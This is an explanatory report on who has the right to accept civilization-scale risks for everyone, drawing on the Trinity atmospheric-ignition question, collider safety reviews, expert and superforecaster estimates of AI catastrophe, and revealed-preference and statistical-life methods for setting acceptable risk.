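# Who may set acceptable levels of civilization-scale risk: experts, democracies or developers

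## What it means to accept a risk on behalf of everyone

A civilization-scale risk is the chance of an event that would kill or permanently cripple much or all of humanity. Some of these risks come from nature, such as a large asteroid impact. Others come from things people choose to do, such as keeping nuclear arsenals, altering viruses or building very capable AI. In these cases, somebody decides, openly or by default, that the chance of disaster is low enough to go ahead. A risk that a decision-maker treats as low enough, given the benefits and the alternatives, is usually called an acceptable risk.

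Existential risk is a narrower term, for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed two billion people, and from which the survivors recovered, would be a civilization-scale disaster but not an existential one. Extinction is clear enough, but philosophers dispute how to define the permanent loss of humanity's prospects because they don't agree on what those prospects are. For example, it is unclear whether a permanent world dictatorship would count if most people living under it were content.

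A standard historical example of the question of who may accept such a risk for everyone else is the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a few theorists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. At that meeting, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might set off fusion in the air, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Fission splits heavy nuclei and releases enormous heat. At high enough temperatures, light nuclei fuse and release more. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if two nitrogen nuclei fused and heated the air around them enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. But hot air also loses energy as radiation, and if it loses energy faster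 than fusion supplies it, the reaction stops.

Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction would die out. Robert Serber, who was in the room, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that the question lasted "only for a few hours". Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the test, as report LA-602. They made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments appear in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. That was uncomfortably close given how little anyone had measured, but it applied only at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb then in prospect. Physicists repeated the work in 1951 and again in the 1970s,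 and confirmed that a runaway reaction cannot happen on Earth.

The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from an interview Arthur Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which she published in 1959 in a Sunday supplement, *The American Weekly*. Compton directed the Chicago arm of the project and was Oppenheimer's superior. According to Buck, he had decided to stop the work if the calculated chance of igniting the world was above about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly below that. Compton also said that it would have been better to submit to the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

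There are reasons to doubt both the interview and Compton's figure. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than three in a million. Bethe called the story nonsense and told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations. The physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) reports Bethe's reply that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

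Kent, however, points out that Compton never corrected Buck, as far as Kent knows, even though the article portrayed Compton as having gambled with the human race. Kent infers that Compton did tell Buck about a limit of three in a million. Bethe's dismissals also deserve less weight, because Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Compton probably did say something of the kind years afterwards, but there is no good evidence that such a limit governed the Trinity test.

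It is clearer who knew of the risk. The Berkeley theorists did, as did Compton and the project's military head, General Leslie Groves. Compton says Oppenheimer crossed the country to a lakeside in Michigan to tell him. Serber says Oppenheimer mentioned it by phone, which was a mistake because Compton did not keep quiet about it. In a passage from Garrett Graff's oral history that Slashdot reproduces, Groves recalls being annoyed with Enrico Fermi for offering bets just before the test on whether the bomb would destroy the world or merely New Mexico. Bethe took the offer as a joke to relieve the tension.

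Serber recalls that the question of a runaway reaction got into a document sent to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent a query back. Officials thus asked the scientists about safety, but nobody in these recollections asked an official, elected or otherwise, whether a small remaining chance would be acceptable. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the dangers to life on earth. Hitler is the one head of government who certainly discussed a runaway reaction. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a glowing star, though Ball adds that the German project stalled for other reasons.

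Trinity is an extreme case because the whole project was secret and took place during a world war. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the bomb as a case study for later technologies, but warns that the comparison is limited because the world is no longer on the brink of total war and private companies may now do what governments did then. At its peak, the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population, by Ord's estimate, but the group that weighed the chance of igniting the atmosphere was small enough to fit in one office.

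### An estimate, a limit, a right and an account

Compton's story, true or not, runs together several things that are easier to judge apart.

One part of accepting a risk is estimating its probability. That was work for Bethe and Konopinski, who were right about the physics but never produced a probability. Kent found no risk estimate in LA-602, nor anything from which a reader could derive one. The report contains a physical argument that ignition will not happen, and an admission of a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than those analysed. Bethe thought probabilities were irrelevant because ignition was impossible.

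Setting an acceptable level of risk is different from calculating the risk. Kent notes that "three in a million" makes sense as the risk Compton was prepared to tolerate to get the bomb during that war, but not as the result of a calculation. Such a figure can't be derived from nuclear physics, because it depends on how likely a German bomb was, how bad it would have been, and how much weight to give people in Brazil or India who had no part in the decision. Bethe knew more about nitrogen nuclei than almost anyone alive, but that knowledge didn't help answer these questions.

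Even if three in a million was a sensible limit in 1942, that would not show that Compton had the right to set it. Similarly, a passer-by might make a sound decision about a stranger's surgery but would have no authority to make it.

Finally, accepting a risk on behalf of everyone means being answerable for it afterwards. Nobody held an inquiry into the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and nobody would have been left to hold one if it had ignited. LA-602 stayed classified until 1973, and few people outside the project had heard of the scare before Buck's article. Kent remarks that the article caused no controversy. For a risk of this kind, someone therefore has to examine the decision beforehand, or after a lucky outcome.

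Scientists still slide from one of these to another, and Kent's paper describes one case. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start a new collider, and a group of physicists reviewed the suggestion that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the risk, and said that two of these bounds, one of them about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Calling that margin comfortable was a judgment about what risk is acceptable, and an astonishing one. After Kent and others objected, the group withdrew the phrase and wrote instead, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". This was an honest correction, but it meant that nobody was setting the limit. As Kent understood it, the government had by then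 approved the experiment partly on the strength of the first version, and nobody sought its approval again. Kent objects that such limits keep being set ad hoc, by the personal standards of whichever scientists the people running the facility choose to consult.

### Who might decide

Legitimacy, the right at issue here, has two senses. A decision-maker has moral legitimacy if it has the right to make decisions that bind other people, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. Decision-makers often have one without the other. The calm of Buck's readers in 1959 is weak evidence that Americans were content, in retrospect, to have had physicists decide, but it is not evidence that the physicists had the right to. In this report, "legitimacy" on its own means the moral kind.

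The four main candidates to make the decision are experts, who understand the hazard best; elected bodies, meaning legislatures and the governments that answer to them; affected publics, who would bear the harm; and developers, who build the technology and stand to gain from it. For a civilization-scale risk, the affected public is everyone, including the great majority who have no vote in the country where the project is going ahead. At Los Alamos the experts and the developers were the same people, which is one reason the case is hard to interpret. Anyone who thinks the physicists should have decided still has to say whether that is because they understood the bomb or because they were building it.

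Writers often confuse two further terms for rule by the knowledgeable. Technocracy is an arrangement in which appointed specialists make the decision, whether or not an elected body has delegated it to them. Epistocracy is the view that political power should go to people according to their knowledge or competence. A parliament that hands reactor safety to an agency of engineers, and can take it back, has set up a small technocracy without endorsing epistocracy. The Manhattan Project was technocratic in roughly this way. Roosevelt's government had given Groves and the scientists the job of making a bomb. It is much less clear that it had given them the job of deciding what chance of ending the world was acceptable, since nobody seems to have thought of that when assigning the work.

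Practice today varies. In some industries regulators have set numerical safety limits, and several AI companies have written limits of their own.

### One chance in a million, every year

Suppose that each year a technology operates, it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. How anyone could know this figure is a separate question, set aside for now.

The standard way to size up such a risk is to multiply the probability by the number of deaths, which gives the expected deaths, an average over all the ways that things might go:

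0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths a year.

The same hazard looks different depending on how it is described. For any single person, it is an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, which most people would ignore. Over a century, it is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies. It also equals 8,000 expected deaths a year, a serious toll for one technology, though road crashes worldwide kill more than a hundred times as many people. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was similar in size, equal to about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

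Some physicists reject the multiplication. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a CERN panel on the collider question, called it "absurd" to multiply so small a probability by the population of the world. Kent's answer runs as follows. The CERN group had put the chance of the collider destroying the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years, and described this as a safe bound. With 6 billion people then alive, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Now suppose that the machine were certain to kill exactly 120 people. No government would have authorized it. But if a community is averse to gambling, and if the loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one, then a gamble that averages 120 deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. So a risk as high as the bound would be unacceptable too. (The bound was a ceiling. The true risk was very probably zero.)

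Kent's argument is good, but it has a weak point. Kent takes the aversion to gambling from insurance and investment, where it describes how people treat money, and someone could decline to apply it to lives. Still, de Rujula needs a reason, beyond the word "absurd", why 120 expected deaths should stop mattering when they come from a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

Kent regards expected deaths as an underestimate of what is at stake, partly because the sum leaves out everyone who would have lived later. It also leaves out how the deaths would be distributed among people alive now. In the example, 8,000 expected deaths a year means that almost every year brings none and one year might bring 8 billion. An ordinary hazard that killed 8,000 people a year would leave survivors to bury the dead, compensate the families and change the rules. Here everyone bears the risk at once, including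 people who gain nothing from the technology and have never heard of it, so nobody would be left unharmed to help. People who dislike the odds of flying can take the train, and a family can move away from a chemical works at some cost, but nobody can opt out of this risk.

People also cannot learn from this kind of disaster after it happens, whereas aviation became safe in large part because investigators studied wreckage. Anyone who looks back on the example technology's record will find no disaster in it, whatever the true risk. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million, fifty years without one are 99.995 per cent likely. If the chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse, they are still 99.5 per cent likely. The operators could be wrong by that factor for their whole careers and never see a disaster, so whoever estimates such a risk needs evidence other than experience of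 the disaster.

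## How well experts can estimate the chance of catastrophe

Arguments for leaving dangerous decisions to experts usually assume that experts can estimate the danger better than other people. That is easy to believe about car crashes, because bad estimates soon prove wrong. But estimating the chance of an event that has never happened requires either a theory, as Bethe used for burning nitrogen, or informed judgment, which most people use to forecast what AI will do this century.

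### When the argument is the weak point

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call it naïve to take that figure at face value. It is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

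P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is then

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong, rather than that everyone had been fantastically unlucky. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible fares no better. Bethe's certainty about the atmosphere sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term alone.

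One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a risk assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals suggesting that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is presumably higher. Physicists checking whether an experiment might end the world probably take more care than the average author, but care doesn't prevent every error. Hospital staff know that a mistake can kill, and they still get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

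A risk estimate can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. On March 1, 1954, American weapons designers exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers, at Los Alamos, understood the theory well enough, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The yield was about two to four times what they predicted, a larger error than the narrowest safety margin in LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which was a factor of only 1.6.

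An estimate can be wrong because the theory behind it is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming the Earth.

### The collider reports

The safety reports on particle colliders are a good test of this reasoning, because physicists wrote them specifically to address whether a collider could end the world, and critics, some of whom went to court, read them closely.

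People feared that the collider at Brookhaven would make strange matter that could consume the Earth. The Moon's survival is reassuring because cosmic rays constantly strike it, many at higher energies than any collider can reach. But debris from these strikes flies off at great speed, whereas beams that collide head-on can leave slow debris, which is more likely to react. So the CERN group estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would make by hitting each other in open space, how much of it would end up inside new stars, and how many stellar explosions would follow. The group compared this estimate with the explosions astronomers see to get the bound that Kent used, 2 in 100 million over ten years.

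Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the calculation. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 per cent, which is far larger than the bound.

In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument that every expert reviewer had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their repaired argument, which used a model of when planets form, put the risk below one in a trillion a year and was more reassuring than the original.

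Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a stronger case in 2008 for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which people feared would create dangerous black holes. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the fact that cosmic rays have done no harm would then be evidence that the collider was safe. If the holes lost their charge, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. However, arguments by the same two physicists are not wholly independent.

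Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That figure must be conditional on their argument being sound, because nobody can be that certain of having made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues then worked out what would make the collider acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

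This criticism seems a little hard on the physicists, because a failed proof of safety is not by itself a reason to expect a disaster, as the Brookhaven episode shows. But anyone who says the danger would be tiny even if the report were wrong is making another safety argument, which could also be flawed. Nobody knows how to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is wrong, and in such cases that probability matters more than anything in the report.

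Ord and colleagues address the common worry that this reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless. Where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

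The same goes for the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. If the engineers' argument for that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the yearly chance of killing everyone is one in a hundred if it is flawed, the total is about 11 in a million. Expected deaths rise from 8,000 a year to about 88,000. If a flaw would make the yearly chance only one in a thousand, the total is about 2 in a million.

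### Asking forecasters

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor disaster even though few have happened. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts identified the smaller failures that would together cause a disaster, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities. Parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough that analysts can count the failures. But this method works only if engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that such a list isn't possible for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. So most estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI come from asking people what they think.

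The most elaborate attempt to estimate these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The others were mostly specialists in particular dangers. Participants wrote out their reasons, worked in teams and could win money for persuading others. The organisers had no practical way to reward accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people who correctly guessed what the other participants would forecast.

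The overall medians below come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI figures come from a fuller account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and are based on forecasts by about 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters.

| Median forecast | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
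| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when the risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast is remote. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. But the sceptics faced no greater risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100, so the explanation may fit them equally well.

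Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that specialist knowledge does not fully explain their estimates. They may have shared a well-founded view of how fragile civilization is, but the pattern could as easily reflect temperament.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, which is some support for trusting experts. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance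 of this happening so early, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

The people who did best on the short-run questions disagreed about extinction, and the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Waiting will not do much to settle the disagreement either. The AI specialists gave a 97 per cent chance that humanity would reach 2100 without AI having destroyed it, and the superforecasters gave 99.62 per cent, so that outcome would hardly count against either group.

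Part of the dispute is about timing. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 people concerned about it. The two groups were closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

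### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers may not be good at forecasting, and superforecasters may know little about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. Selection is another problem. In the tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction unusually seriously, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out. The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected experts to be less affected by wording, but the tournament did not test this.

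*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, 272 specialists from 37 countries, about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming no new precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 per cent. With cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12 per cent, but none of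 the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

These numbers look far worse than the tournament's, in which AI specialists gave a 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. One large reason is that "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A wave of cybercrime could qualify without killing anyone, so the figures are poor evidence about civilization-scale risk. They also cannot be added together, because one disaster might fall under several headings. The participants disagreed most about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes, which is the point at issue here.

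Participants qualified with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, and some nominated themselves. People who think the danger is overblown seldom make a career of studying it. Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. Executives at such companies have given their own probabilities, but they have an obvious stake in the answer.

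The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel as well. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate of this happening by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Splitting the question this way is an improvement because events will soon show how fast AI is progressing, even if experts still disagree about its dangers.

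### What the estimates can support

Rough and disputed numerical estimates are still worth having, because when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have nothing better to work with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings.

Whether such estimates can show that a risk is acceptable depends on the limit and the period. Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI each year. From 2022 to 2100, that allows a total of about 0.008 per cent. The superforecasters' median is nearly 50 times as high and the AI specialists' nearly 400 times, so the risk exceeds the limit whichever group is right. Up to 2030, however, the limit is about 0.0008 per cent. The superforecasters' median is well below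 the limit, while the specialists' is 25 times the limit.

Estimates can also help to set priorities. In surveys by Hadshar and the institute, both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to be divided among existential risks, despite their disagreement about extinction. But such opinions cannot establish that a risk is below one in a million. That would take several independent arguments for safety, like those physicists assembled for the Large Hadron Collider, and even those arguments might share a mistake.

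The premise that experts estimate risk better than voters is therefore much stronger for colliders than for AI. Physicists know more than voters about strange matter, and others can check their arguments. With AI, an official who wants to defer to the experts must first decide who they are. The AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and neither group has a track record that could justify choosing it over the other.

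## Inferring acceptable risk from what people already accept

Even a perfect estimate of a risk would not show whether the risk is acceptable. Experts could also set the standard, but then everyone else would have to live by the experts' values. Some engineers and economists have instead tried to infer a standard from the public's behaviour, such as the extra pay people want for dangerous work and the industries they tolerate. This method relies on revealed preferences, rather than the expressed preferences collected by asking people. Its appeal is that ordinary people have in some sense set the limit themselves, without a vote.

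### Starr's curves

The best-known attempt is Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr, an engineer and a dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied accidental deaths from technologies in public use. For each activity, he divided the number of deaths by the total hours people spent exposed to it, which gave a risk per person per hour. He measured the benefit in dollars. For activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, he used the amount the average participant spent on them. For things people can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply, he used the amount they added to the average person's income. He then plotted risk against benefit. If society has settled into a stable balance between the two, the plot shows how much risk it accepts for a given benefit.

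Starr drew three tentative lessons. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those they don't. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Driving, for example, had become nearly universal as its hourly risk fell to slightly below that of disease.

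These rules would probably allow the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. About 1 per cent of Americans died each year in Starr's time, mostly of disease. If people accept roughly that much risk from activities they choose, and a thousandth of it from those they don't, the limit for an unchosen risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year. The technology's risk is a tenth of that. It passes because deaths per hour of exposure measure the danger to one person, which is the same whether the deaths are spread over many years or happen all at once.

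The geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticized Starr's approach in a newspaper column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure as the standard for nuclear plants. Lederberg pointed out that if a nuclear accident caused ten fatal cancers, a plant could have such an accident every two and a half years and still meet the standard. He thought Starr was asking "the wrong questions for risk analysis", and complained that the calculation also left out genetic mutations and injuries to unborn children.

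Starr wrote back, denying any attempt to "establish or advocate social value criteria". He said he had aimed to describe the trade-offs society had made, and had used the power-station example to show that owners protecting their investment might demand more safety than the public did. That is a fair defence of the paper, but if the paper only describes past trade-offs, it doesn't establish what risks anyone ought to accept.

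### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, worried that people were citing Starr's curves as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour, and reran the analysis on the same data. The cube law came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. Most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself, and only a little for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the basic work, the cubic relationship became roughly linear. They also cited a 1971 study that added other kinds of mining and more states and found no justification for inferring any relationship.

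The rest of the evidence for the cube law came from comparing activities. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four points, including natural hazards, which had no measured benefit and was placed arbitrarily on the chart. The other three gave a power of about six. The two fitted curves crossed, so no single ratio, 1,000 or otherwise, separated voluntary from involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen didn't believe their own curves either, because with so few points, moving one changes the fit substantially.

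The position of a point also depends on how the benefit is valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much of the economy depended on it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's sales and got about $100, but did not claim that either figure was correct. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

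The disease yardstick had a simpler problem. Driving spread as it became safer, but disposable incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, and people may have bought cars because they had more money.

The numbers are not fit for use in regulation, but Otway and Cohen still thought it likely that people generally tolerate more danger when they have some control over it. Psychologists later tested this idea by asking people directly.

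### Whether people chose what they tolerate

People put up with many risks they did not choose, and better data would not remove this deeper difficulty. Starr applied the method to the Vietnam War and found that the risk, as seen by society as a whole, was not very different from that of disease. Many of the soldiers were conscripts, so calling this an accepted risk means relying on the acceptance of people who stayed at home.

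Wages raise a similar doubt. If miners were selling their safety at a fair price, the more dangerous mines should have paid more. Otway and Cohen found that small American coal mines had higher accident rates than large ones and generally paid less. One plausible reason is that miners who could get a job at a better mine had already taken it. We can learn from a wage what someone accepted given the alternatives, but little about whether those alternatives were fair.

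People choose according to how dangerous they believe an activity is, but accident statistics record only how dangerous it was. Someone who took up smoking in 1935, for example, did not knowingly accept a risk of lung cancer. Lederberg made a related point about markets. Householders who pay for safer wiring reveal something about how much they value avoiding electrocution, but nobody can buy personal protection from a nuclear accident in the same way. Lederberg was "not sure where I could emigrate" to escape one.

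Humanity has made no past choice about extinction from which to infer an acceptable risk. Starr's method relies on society having found its balance "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", and extinction allows no corrective steps. The nearest precedent is the nuclear arsenals. One set of forecasts puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year. This risk seems to persist because a few governments built the weapons and nobody has found a safe way to get rid of them, not because humanity accepted it. Taken literally, Starr's method would still count the risk as accepted, which implies that a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is thousands of times safer than it needs to be.

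### The value of a statistical life

Economists use a more modest version of the idea to put a price on safety. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* cites labour-market studies which find that American workers who face an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year earn about $61 more. Together, 100,000 of these workers receive an extra $6.1 million, and on average one more of them dies. This sum is the value of a statistical life, defined as the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The name is unfortunate because the figure is a price for small risks, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $6.1 million.

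Government agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

Take $10 million as a round number and apply it to the one-in-a-million technology. About 340 million people live in the United States, so the calculation is

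0.000001 × 340,000,000 = 340 expected American deaths a year

340 × $10 million = $3.4 billion a year,

or $10 for each American. On this view, the government should pay up to $3.4 billion a year to remove the risk. Equally, it should allow the technology if Americans gain more than $3.4 billion a year from it.

The second half of that conclusion is alarming because the calculation sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. A technology that raised output by 1 per cent would add $300 billion a year, which by this calculation would justify a yearly chance of about 88 in a million of killing everyone. Over a century, that is nearly a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

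The $3.4 billion figure also leaves out most of the harm, because about 7,660 of the 8,000 expected deaths a year are outside the United States. Valuing those deaths at the same rate raises the cost to $80 billion. Using what people in each country would pay to reduce the risk would give a lower total, but only because most people outside the United States are poorer than Americans.

People not yet born are missing as well. An agency could add them, but agencies discount future benefits, and at 7 per cent a year a life saved a century from now counts for about a thousandth of a life saved today. Kent, the physicist who criticised the collider reports, instead scaled up British radiation limits to the whole planet and counted every future life that a catastrophe would prevent. Kent concluded that an acceptable risk would have to be far below 10⁻²² a year. The example technology's risk is more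 than 10¹⁶ times higher, so the choice of whom to count matters far more here than any refinement of the wage studies. Kent granted that counting future lives this way was controversial and that most people might disagree, in which case policy should follow the majority.

Human extinction is harder to price than an individual death. Roofers who take dangerous jobs for extra pay expect that if they die at work, their children will still grow up and their town will carry on. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds this difference into an economic model. Unless people are purely selfish, having children partly hedges against their own deaths, but nothing hedges against extinction. The roofers' extra pay is therefore evidence of how they value the risk of their own deaths, which is a different and less bad event than extinction.

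The price people will pay to avoid a risk also may not scale in proportion to the risk. Studies typically measure what people will pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000, and for much smaller risks people seem to pay proportionally less. The American judge Richard Posner therefore valued each life at only $50,000 when assessing a collider disaster, as Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). At that value, the one-in-a-million technology's cost to Americans falls from $3.4 billion a year to $17 million a year.

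Johnson objects that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it, and restores a standard figure of $5 million. This doesn't quite answer Posner, since the figure was never the value of a life. A worse problem with Posner's discount is that the total cost assigned to a set of risks depends on how officials group them. Suppose that 100 technologies each carry a one-in-a-million risk. If officials assess them separately, each gets the discounted rate, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for which people demand the full rate. People's indifference to tiny probabilities more likely reflects the difficulty of imagining them than a considered view about what they are worth.

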